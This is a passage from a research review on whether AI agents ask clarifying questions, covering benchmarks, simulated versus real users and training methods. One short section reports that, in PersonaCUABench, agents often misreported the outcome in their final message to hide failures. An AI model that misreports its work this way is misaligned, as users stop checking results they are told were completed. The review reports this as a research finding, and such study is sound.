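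Evidence from real students is less alarming but harder to interpret. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 900 conversations with 35 chatbots that teachers had set up, most of them running on Claude models. The chatbots gave away answers too early in 8.6% of conversations, and in 57% of those they hadn't first checked what the student knew. They taught without checking in roughly 5 to 10% of all conversations. That rate is low, but only eight of the chatbots were mainly for learning. The others gave information or helped with tasks, and may seldom have needed to check what students knew.

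Asking these students more questions wouldn't always have helped. In 21% of conversations, a chatbot asked several questions at once and the student answered at most one of them.

### What patients believe, fear and expect

In medicine, an agent can ask many questions without learning what the patient thinks. It might ask when a pain began, which is a clinical fact even if only the patient knows it. But if a patient skips his tablets because he believes they are addictive, his doctor needs to know about that belief. He may also fear a stroke, or expect the doctor to prescribe something else.

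Tests of medical questioning can reward fact-finding alone. In *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026), a simulated patient opens with the most prominent symptoms and gives further details only when the doctor asks about them. The patient is also instructed not to answer general questions such as "Tell me about your pain", but to ask what exactly the doctor wants to know. This penalises open questions, which would give a patient a chance to mention a fear.

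In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), raters score how well a clinician gathers information, and one criterion is whether the clinician elicits the patient's perspective on the illness. But the same score covers clarifying and summarising information and asking about further concerns, so a model could score fairly well without ever asking what the patient thinks is wrong.

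*DischargeBench* (2026), which tests models that give patients discharge instructions, tells the model to check understanding after each important point and to explore a worry fully "if a worry comes up". A model could follow this exactly and never hear about Ben's fear of addiction, because he might repeat the dose and timing correctly without mentioning it.

There is less evidence on whether agents ask about beliefs than on whether they ask about preferences. UserBench, the travel-planning test, hides a traveller's preferences and counts how many the agent finds by asking. MindGames counts appeals to what the target knows, but its target is usually a program. The medical tests above don't separate questions about beliefs from other good questions. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring by language models. Only 20 explicitly modelled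 what the learner knew or felt, and 14 of those used that information to decide what the tutor did next.

### Inferring beliefs without asking

An agent can also try to infer people's beliefs from what they say, so they don't have to answer questions. In a 2026 study by Ruan and colleagues, models gave better solutions when told to infer the user's beliefs first. But researchers need a record of what people actually believed to check how accurate such inferences are.

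In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025, also presented in 2026), Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used recordings of two-person search teams, in which a searcher walked through a building while a director elsewhere guided them with an incomplete map. A team works best when both members have the same picture of the task, called a shared mental model. After each of 1,142 utterances, three language models recorded what each person believed, wanted and had committed to, using only the transcript. Two people did the same, then used video from the searcher's head camera to help make a reference record.

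A language model then counted mismatches with the reference record. These are the totals for the six dialogues:

| Who inferred the beliefs | Mismatches | Of which beliefs without evidence | Mismatches that were real, in one dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (2025) | 1,265 | 645 | 88% |
| Gemma 8.5B | 1,265 | 446 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 3,398 | 1,510 | 73% |
| People | 1,578 | 233 | 52% |

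The last column undermines the apparent finding that people do worse than two of the models. When the researchers checked one dialogue by hand, nearly half of the mismatches attributed to people were the judge's mistakes. If the same error rates held throughout, people would have about 830 real mismatches, Gemma 1,000, o3-mini 1,110 and Claude 2,460. This correction is rough because it rests on one dialogue and ignores any mismatches the judge missed. Each model also judged its own record, while Claude judged the people's.

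The clearest difference is in how often records included beliefs without evidence, which are beliefs attributed to the searcher or director that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts. People recorded these least often, and Claude did so more than six times as often as people, perhaps partly because it wrote more down. An agent that acts on such a belief may explain something the listener already knows, or skip something they don't.

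Neither the people nor the models could see the building or ask questions, so they couldn't have avoided every mismatch. The models' errors clustered where the speakers referred to places or stumbled over their words. A director taking part in the conversation could have asked the searcher which room they were in.

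## Acting on the answer

An agent can ask a useful question and still fail to act correctly on the answer. A director who asks a searcher which room they are in still has to plan the route from that room. Similarly, an agent that asks an analyst whether to use fiscal or calendar quarters, and is told "fiscal", may get the company's year-end wrong, or start with fiscal quarters and switch to calendar ones ten steps later.

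The question may also have been poor. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on coding agents, a useful question asks for information that is likely to affect success and that a typical user can supply. Even good questions don't guarantee a good result. Some MindGames models, for example, asked more questions without winning more.

### One task, several people

*PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) follows requests from the user's first message to the finished task. It has 74 tasks for agents that operate a web browser. Half are information tasks on live websites, such as comparing products, and half are actions on replicas of real sites, such as sending a job offer. Each task comes with a complete instruction from an expert.

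The researchers wrote 44 personas in four groups: experts, older people, young people and busy practical people. A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played each persona. It read the complete instruction and then asked for help as that person would, so it could leave things out or add wishes that weren't in the instruction. The agent saw only this message and could ask up to five questions. The researchers scored the agent by the share of the original requirements it met, except on the action tasks, where the score was all or nothing.

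Nine 2026 models averaged 0.689 when they received the expert's instruction and 0.441 when a persona made the request. Experts' requests did best, at 0.504, and older people's did worst, at 0.402. This table gives the share of persona runs in which each model asked a question, and its scores:

| Model | Asked, information tasks | Asked, action tasks | Score, original instruction | Score, personas |
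|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 0.73 | 0.42 |

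The personas left out more detail on the information tasks, but the agents asked more questions on the action tasks, often only to confirm a step. Grok 4.6 asked almost no questions and still did better with the personas than GPT-6 Astra, which asked the most.

Only 24% of the models' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated. Even when a question on an information task concerned an omitted requirement, the agent went on to meet that requirement in 10 of 33 cases (30%). Agents that had the original instruction met the same requirements 61% of the time.

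### Where the points went

In 1,230 runs, a persona's request scored lower than the original instruction had with the same model and task. The researchers gave each of these runs one main cause:

| Main cause | Share of runs that lost points |
|---|---|
| The agent engaged with what the user had said and still got something wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never mentioned the requirement | 17.1% |
| The agent stopped early because the user had asked it to | 11.2% |
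| The agent stopped early for another reason | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored something the user had said | 2.1% |

"Engaged" means only that the agent acted on a requirement or asked about it, so the first row mixes misreadings with clumsy execution. It probably also includes some bad luck, because each model attempted each request once, and an agent that succeeds about two-thirds of the time will sometimes do worse on a second attempt by chance. The 59.9% is a share of runs, not of points lost. Human raters agreed only modestly with the model that judged what users had mentioned and what agents had engaged with.

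In two of the other rows, the agent didn't really fail the user. One older persona replaced three businesses named in the instruction with a request for a gym nearby. The agent found a different gym, which pleased the user but met none of the requirements. Another persona wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. MiniMax M3 stopped before sending it and scored zero, but the user rated it five out of five. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stopped at the same point, and the same persona rated it two.

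Agents sometimes hid a failure from the user by misreporting the outcome in their final message. Among runs that lost points, this happened in 45% of information runs and 26% of action runs. GPT-6 Astra did this less than most, in 12% and 14%. A user who has answered a question has little reason to check the result when the agent says it followed the answer.

### A profile and a forced question

The researchers then reran GPT-6 Astra with two changes, one at a time, using the same opening messages. In the first rerun, the agent could read the persona's profile, which covers traits such as age, income, patience and familiarity with technology. The agent adapted its style, giving experts longer answers, which they liked better, and older users shorter answers, which met fewer of their requirements. Across all personas, the score fell by 0.027 on information tasks and rose by 0.028 on action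 tasks, though the rise could be due to chance. A profile like this describes the person asking, but seldom what they want from the particular task.

In the second rerun, the agent had to ask at least one question before acting. On average, it asked 2.4 questions per run and took 9.5 more steps, but its score with the personas did not clearly change, going from 0.434 to 0.421. The questions did not bring out what users had omitted. On information tasks, users had mentioned 76% of the requirements by the end of the original runs and 74% by the end of this rerun.

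Forcing the agent to ask a question even seemed to hurt its performance when it already had the complete instruction. On the 36 action tasks, five successes became failures and one failure became a success. In all five new failures, the simulated user replied with a condition that wasn't in the instruction, such as confirming by message before hiring anyone. The agent followed the condition and never submitted anything.

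Something similar happened in the main experiment when an agent asked which year a user meant. All four personas said 2025 or 2026, but the site only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent asked no questions and succeeded.

These inventions were partly a result of the setup. The persona was instructed to answer as such a person plausibly would if the agent asked about something the expert's instruction didn't settle, so it is unsurprising that 78% of the answers added details. Most of these details were harmless, but 9% of the answers contradicted the task. A real customer would usually know which year they were travelling. Still, an agent given the wrong year could have noticed that the site had nothing for 2026 and gone back to the user.

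Wrong answers from the simulated user don't explain the main result, though, because they occurred in only 1.5% of the information runs that lost points and 4.1% of the action runs.

### Why forcing worked elsewhere

Forcing GPT-5 to ask raised its accuracy to 40% in *InteractComp*, whose questions nobody could answer without asking for more information. The simulated user replied from the same hidden description that determined the right answer, so it could invent little. In the question about Hornussen, for example, once the agent had identified the sport, it only had to write the name.

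The browser tasks differ on each point. Users had already mentioned most of the requirements, answers could conflict with the scoring, and the agent had to apply what it learned across dozens of clicks. We can't tell from these two experiments which difference mattered most. Reliable answers are evidently not enough, because forcing GPT-5 to ask questions made it much worse at Wang and colleagues' accounting tasks, where the simulated user also had the correct meaning. The number of questions may matter too. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that agents succeeded more often on airline and shopping tasks when they could ask questions, but that too many questions added noise and distracted them.

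Writing answers beforehand is one way to rule out invented ones. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shop and search for someone wearing a camera. Some requests could refer to several objects in view. If the agent asked a question, it received a reply that identified the object by its position, its place in a sequence, or a visible feature such as colour. Reviewers had checked these replies, which were the same however the agent worded its question, so the test couldn't reward a good question over a vague one. But forcing an agent to ask on tasks like these would show whether it can use an answer known to be true.

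### Real users in place of simulated ones

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated users, and two 2026 studies tested how closely such users resemble people. Both used tau-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop. The agent must follow company policy, and a program checks whether the agent has left the database in the right state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 (2025) as the agent. They compared these conversations with those of 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%.

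The simulated customers were easier to serve. A simulator might open with a name, an email address, an order number and a date, where a person would write that they needed help with a return. People sent short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Better models weren't reliably more realistic, and GPT-5-mini's overall resemblance to the people the researchers had observed fell when they prompted it to behave more like them.

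People also disagreed with the scoring program. They judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it had marked as passes. A pass or fail score also can't distinguish between completing the task, completing part of it, and correctly refusing something that company policy forbids.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 of the 115 shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. On the full set, the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76% depending on which model played the customer. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded on 51% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that a simulator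 with a single way of talking would not show.

Results with simulated customers were also a poor guide to which tasks were hard. The agent succeeded 31% of the time with Americans on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and 39% of the time on tasks where its success rate in simulation was 60%. These gaps are probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, so the agent's complete failure on some tasks in simulation was bad luck.

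The most useful result for interpreting other benchmarks is that the researchers blamed the agent alone for 49% of failed conversations with simulated customers and 24% of those with people, after reading 45 of each. People misunderstood their task, left out parts of it, or did only some of what the agent asked more often than simulated customers did.

Some evidence supports simulation. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators saw pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and had to pick the real one. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, which isn't reliably different from guessing. But a simulated user can sound like a person and still give the agent more help than a person would.

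### Which results this weakens

The figures for how much asking helps depend most on the simulated user. Claude Opus 4.5 in LHAW and GPT-5.6 Luna in SWE-Clar succeeded far more often when they could ask, but both simulated users had the missing information and were ready to give it. The high scores on HiL-Bench's leaderboard depend on the same kind of help. A real client may not know the answer, may reply to a different question, or may be unavailable.

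Simulating the user could make a test of preferences either harder or easier than it would be with real people. UserBench's simulated traveller only hints at what they want, and many real travellers would be more direct. MindGames is the clearest case of a simulation that was harder than reality, since o3 rarely won its hidden games against the program but did much better against people.

Findings about whether agents ask at all depend less on how realistic the simulated user's answers are, because an agent chooses its first question before it hears any answer. But they still depend on the opening request. If real people's opening requests include less information than simulated ones, agents in real use face more gaps than the benchmarks suggest, though those gaps may also be easier to notice.

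*PersonaCUABench* attributes most losses to what agents did after hearing the user. With real users, more losses would probably come from things people forgot to say or explained badly. The benchmark's personas do omit things on purpose, which makes them more realistic than tau-bench's customers in this respect. Its satisfaction scores are less trustworthy, because two human raters who read the same conversations exactly matched the simulated user's rating only about 37% of the time.

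Simulated tests may still be useful for comparing agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check that the agents rank the same way. Their evidence covers only customer service, and the human participants were also playing roles.

### Losing track over several turns

An agent that asks questions receives the task in pieces, and this alone can lower its performance. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into parts and had a simulated user reveal at most one part per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

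The performance of 15 models from 2024 and 2025 fell by an average of 39% when they received the details of a task over several messages instead of all at once. The models guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early, and then kept it even when the user's next message showed that it was wrong.

Newer models lose less. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, distinguished three things that can happen in a conversation. The user may reveal a detail, revise one, or switch to a related task. These are the accuracies of GPT-5.5 (2026) when each happened twice:

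| What the user did | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated everything at once | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Revealed details gradually | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Revised details | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Switched tasks | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Did all three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Gradual disclosure most closely resembles what happens when an agent asks questions, and outside web search it lowered GPT-5.5's scores by only 3 to 6 points. In maths and database queries, switching tasks lowered scores more than gradual disclosure did, probably because the model had to discard some of the earlier information and keep the rest. The tests used between 50 and 200 problems per subject, so differences of a few points mean little.

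At every turn, the researchers restated everything the user currently wanted, to test whether the model had lost track of the request or simply failed to act on it. This raised accuracy on database queries that followed a task switch from 65% to 75%, still short of 80%. Most of the loss therefore came from losing track of the request, and older messages may have caused the rest by distracting the model.

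Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested more directly whether a model can remember a rule without obeying it. A user sets a standing rule, such as always answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asks about other things. At a chosen turn, the researchers copy the conversation. In one copy, they ask the model to state the rule. In the other, they give it a new request that might lead it to break the rule.

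In 88.6% of the failures (70 of 79), the model could state the rule it had just failed to follow. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. The other six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (both 2026), succeeded at least 90% of the time. The average success rate was almost the same after 12 turns (90.0%) as after three (90.9%). The study is therefore better evidence that a model can break a rule it can state than that longer conversations make models less likely to follow rules.

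Models seem to have trouble when requirements accumulate, especially in programming. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight turns of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40 to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. An agent acting on a user's answers can likewise satisfy the latest one by undoing work that satisfied an earlier one. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that models followed several instructions less well when the user added them over time than when the user gave them all at once.

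The loss isn't inevitable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering, and at least one kept nearly all its accuracy when the question arrived in pieces. Some others did worse as soon as the researchers reworded the question as conversational clues, so some apparent forgetting may be trouble with the wording. In *EgoUseBench*, more changes to a request didn't consistently lower agents' success. They had more trouble when something new in view showed that an earlier choice had been wrong.

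The simulated user may be partly responsible here too. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the user in Laban and colleagues' experiment never objects when the model makes a false assumption. A real person who saw an agent ignore the melting snowballs would often object. The 2026 study recovered much of the lost performance by rewriting the user's input to make the intention clearer. An agent could similarly restate the whole request after the user's last answer, so that the user could correct a wrong assumption before any work depended on it.

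## Training and instructing agents to ask

The simplest way to get an agent to ask questions is to tell it to. Developers can do this even with models they can't retrain. But a model may follow the instruction without getting any better at judging when to ask or what to ask about.

### Plain instructions

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (September 2026) compares three prompts for Qwen2.5-7B (2024) on ambiguous and unambiguous questions about company accounts. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

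| Instruction | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Ask first, then answer | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Reason, then choose whether to ask | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |

The model did worse when it had to ask every time than when it never asked. When it could choose, it asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones, so its higher score can't have come from good judgement about when to ask. It probably came from the reasoning.

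The model's questions could also be too vague to help. One user wanted a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce future tax), and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model asked, "Could you provide more context?" When the user repeated the request, the model answered 131,028, apparently by combining figures. A trained version of the model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure, 73,260.

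Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) report in *CollabLLM* that prompting Llama 3.1 8B (2024) to ask follow-up and clarifying questions raised its success rate slightly, from 9.3% to 11.0% on programming tasks and from 11.0% to 12.5% on maths. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions, and one person who tried it complained of getting the same questions "over and over".

Stronger models can benefit more from an instruction. In MindGames, o1-preview won far more hidden games after seeing one sample game. The best 2026 models pass nearly four in five HiL-Bench tasks when told to ask about what they can't find out.

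### Learning from conversations that worked

An early training method had a model learn from its own best questions. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, used it to train Mistral-7B (2023) on everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. A larger model, Mixtral 8x7B (2023), played the user according to a written persona. One persona was an astrophysicist who lives at a remote research station and likes sailing. The method works as follows:

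1. GPT-4 reads the persona and writes an ideal reply to the request.
2. Mistral, which can't see the persona, has ten conversations with the simulated user, each up to three turns long.
3. The researchers calculate how likely the original Mistral would be to write the ideal reply after each conversation, and keep the conversation that makes it likeliest.
4. They train Mistral on its own questions from those conversations and on its own final replies, then repeat the process.

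After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's 72% of the time. With other models playing the user, the figure peaked at 65% and 62%. Without the final replies in its training, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions.

Better questions seem to explain only a small part of the 72%. When the original model wrote replies based on the trained model's conversations, GPT-4 preferred them to the original model's usual replies at most 57% of the time, and only 50% after a third round. The trained model apparently learned mainly to use what the user told it.

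### Judging a reply by what follows

Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of single replies. Raters who don't see the rest of the conversation may prefer a complete answer to a question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, therefore rated questions by the answers the assistant went on to give.

Suppose ten people ask who won the football championship, and six mean soccer while four mean American football. A direct answer can satisfy at most six of them, but asking which sport they mean can satisfy all ten if the model then answers correctly. During training, simulated users replied to each candidate question. The training method favored the response, whether a question or a direct answer, that got the most users the answer they expected. It favored the direct answer in a tie, to discourage needless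 questions.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B (2023), Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B (both 2024) on real Google queries. When the models always asked one question, their answers scored 4 to 6 points higher (out of 100) than with a conventional reward model that rates single replies.

Training helped less with deciding when to ask. Llama 2's decisions matched human judgements of which queries were ambiguous 54% of the time, compared with 52% for random decisions and 49% for a version of the model prompted to reason about ambiguity first. Llama 2 did better at recognising clear queries that it could already answer correctly, with 62% accuracy against 55% for random decisions.

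Some of the gain may also come from hints, because the simulated users knew the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded any reply that contained it, but other replies could still have narrowed it down. Even on clear queries, where there should be nothing to clarify, Llama 2 scored 38 when it asked a question and 25 when it had been trained to answer directly. A real person who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer and can't give such hints.

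Wu and colleagues looked further ahead. For each candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini (2024) plays the user for the next few turns. The reward combines the quality of the final result with another model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Here is how Llama 3.1 8B did with the prompt described earlier and after one version of this training:

| Measure | Prompted | Trained |
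|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks passed | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, programming (0–100) | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity, maths (0–100) | 46 | 60 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance, but the model still failed most tasks. Interactivity rose much more than success did, perhaps because the training rewarded it directly.

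After training only on programming, a model also asked for clarification more often when answering questions about short passages, including when it didn't need to. It did so for 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and for 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### Rewarding each gap found

Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a model for its questions but not for completing the task. They trained Qwen3 32B (2025) on HiL-Bench tasks, where it could ask questions at any point and the benchmark's tool returned stored answers. The model received 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or asked about a gap it had already resolved. At the end it also received the share of gaps it had found, so finding three out of four added 0.75.

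The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. Ask-F1, the benchmark's score for questions, rose along with the pass rate. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other, though less. The researchers plot these gains without stating the numbers, and in a test of 30 tasks, a single task changes the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

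Success probably rose because an agent can't pass a HiL-Bench task without resolving every gap. In ordinary work, where many gaps make no difference, finding more of them might not help.

Elfeki and colleagues conclude from the transfer that the model learned to detect uncertainty in general. It may also have learned something simpler, such as to ask questions whatever the request. Every task had at least three gaps, so the model never practised on a complete request, which needs no questions.

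An agent can also earn reward despite asking many wasted questions. In a task with four gaps, finding a gap earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, and a question that finds no new gap loses 0.1. A question with probability p of finding a new gap is therefore worth asking if 0.55p is greater than 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above about 15%. An agent could ask six questions to settle one detail and still gain reward overall. Few users would put up with that, so a developer would probably want a larger penalty for wasted questions and some requests with no gaps in the training data.

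### Measuring what an answer reveals

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (June 2026) rewards a question by how much the question and its answer raise the likelihood that the model assigns to a written statement of the user's true goal. This doesn't require a list of missing information. The reward is a proxy for expected information gain, which would take too much computation to calculate over every possible goal and answer. It is zero if the model doesn't ask and can be negative if the exchange only adds confusion.

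Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B (2025), to work alongside an agent on tau-bench's customer-service tasks. After each of the agent's tool calls, this "clarifier" could ask the user a question. Training rewarded each question separately. The researchers used a simulated user that gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because one that revealed everything in reply to a vague question would have taught the clarifier to ask vague questions.

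Training used only shopping tasks, so the airline tasks test transfer. With Qwen3-8B (2025) as the agent, the success rates were:

| Clarifier | Shopping | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
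| None, but the agent had the full request | 20% | 16% | 0 |

The gains in success are small. Three percentage points on 50 airline tasks is one or two tasks, though the figures are averages over three runs. There was also little room for improvement, because the agent failed at least 80% of the tasks even when it had the full request.

Average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to about 27%. The clearer benefit of training was fewer questions. When DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) was the agent, an untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier helped as much as the trained one but asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7.

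CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measures the likelihood of the correct answer instead of the user's goal. It trains Qwen2.5 models that can ask up to three questions, with GPT-4o as the user. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, calculates the gain from each reply:

gain = ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without the reply)

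The researchers limit this gain to between −0.5 and 2, and the model receives 0.3 times the result. It also receives up to 1 for its final answer. It receives another 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one.

Suppose the frozen copy gives the figure 73,260 a probability of 20% before the user replies. The user says "as of December 31, 2019", and the probability rises to 80%. The gain is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which earns 0.42. If the user only repeats the request, the probability stays at 20% and the question earns nothing. The possible totals are:

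| What the model does | Answer | Question | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which period, answers correctly | 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.72 |
| Asks for "more context", answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Doesn't ask, guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Doesn't ask, answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

These totals are only a guide, because training rescales the reward for questions and the other rewards separately before combining them. Still, the bonus alone would teach the model to ask even useless questions, since asking one scores 0.6 more than asking nothing when both lead to a wrong answer. Only the reward for information gain distinguishes a useful question from a useless one before the final answer.

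The researchers removed each part in turn and tested the 7-billion-parameter model on the questions about company accounts:

| Training rewards besides the answer | Overall score | Score after asking | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain and bonus | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
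| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |

The model seldom asked when trained without the bonus, and it did worse after asking when trained without the reward for information gain. Before any of this training, the model scored 0.581 and never asked, so nearly half of the total improvement came from practice at answering, with hardly any questions asked.

The full method also led the model to ask many needless clarifying questions. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same proportion, about six in ten of the questions on which the model sought clarification were already clear. The same training gave a much better balance on Gemma-2-9B (2024), which sought clarification on 81% of the ambiguous questions and 3% of the clear ones. Under the same assumption, only about one in six of its clarifying questions was needless.

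CIGAsk also worked on two other datasets, but the researchers retrained the model for each, so these results show that the method transfers but don't show that the learned habit does. Some evidence that the habit transfers comes from two sets of general-knowledge questions that the model hadn't trained on. It asked only 6% and 9% of the time and answered about as accurately as the original model.

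The two information-gain methods differ in which model does the scoring. The June method uses the model in training to calculate the likelihoods, and its average reward rose steadily. In the CIGAsk experiments, doing the same lowered the model's score from 0.795 to 0.607, and the model asked about only 23% of the ambiguous questions. The two tests differ in too many ways to show which approach is better, and each CIGAsk result comes from a single training run.

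The same training method can produce different results from one run to the next. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) used GRPO, the kind of reinforcement learning that CIGAsk builds on, to train models to work out which object a user means. In one run, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice conversations, although some cases needed two or three questions.

### From simulated users to real ones

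All these methods depend on information that developers usually don't have about real requests, such as what is missing, what the user wants or what the right answer is. CIGAsk also needs each request to be labeled as ambiguous or not. Researchers can supply all this for a benchmark, but ordinary records of conversations with an assistant don't contain it.

The accuracy of the simulated user's answers also affects training. CIGAsk replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-3B as the simulated user, and in a check of eight cases, Qwen2.5-3B answered in line with its instructions only once. When asked which expense it meant, for example, it said research and development, although its instructions said sales and administration. The model trained with this user asked for clarification on 46% of the ambiguous questions instead of 87%, and its overall score fell to 0.677. A 7-billion-parameter simulated user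 answered all eight cases correctly and gave nearly the same training results as GPT-4o.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026) provides the best evidence that such training can help real people. Its researchers removed up to 15 details from each of a set of photograph descriptions and had Qwen3-8B question a simulated user before writing a description for an image generator. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the final description. Training raised this share from 28% to 78% when the model could ask one question per missing detail. Without questions, the share stayed at about 14%, so the model hadn't just become better at guessing.

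The researchers then had 76 people describe a picture to the original and trained models and answer the models' questions for as long as they liked. The trained model produced images closer to the picture, with fewer questions and in less time. But these people could see exactly what they wanted, which most people who ask for an image can't.

When the trained model could decide for itself when to stop, it asked simulated users too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details than when it had to ask one question per missing detail. Its questions were also 22 to 37 words longer than the original model's, so the number of questions understates how much a user has to read. Training with simulated users who ran out of patience gave no clear advantage, even when the users in the test were impatient too.

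The largest model trained in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most have 9 billion or fewer. The results therefore don't show how much such training would add to the strongest 2026 models, which already ask better questions.

A developer could instead reward user satisfaction, which doesn't require known gaps. Wu and colleagues found that their training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4% among 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant. But in an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* found that clarifying questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied, yet spend less time checking the response and accept more errors. They were more likely to accept an error in the part of the decision the question was about. Training on satisfaction could therefore reward an agent that asks a traveller what kind of hotel they like and then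 books one over their stated budget.

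## Why models ask less than they could

If a round of training or one sample game can make a model ask more useful questions, either something kept it from asking them before or it lacked a skill that the training or game taught it. Six explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once.

### Raters prefer an answer to a question

Developers train assistants partly on preference data, in which raters pick the better of two replies without seeing how the conversation would have continued after a question. If this is why models don't ask, raters should prefer direct answers to questions, and training on their choices should make models ask less often.

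Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for patterns without specifying them in advance. They converted each pair of replies into numbers and trained a small network to break the differences between the replies into recurring features. They used a language model to describe each feature in words, then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

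In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised a reply's win rate by 7 percentage points. Between two otherwise equal replies, the direct one would win about 53 or 54 times in 100. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered the win rate by 14 points. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices may simply learn to avoid any uncertainty.

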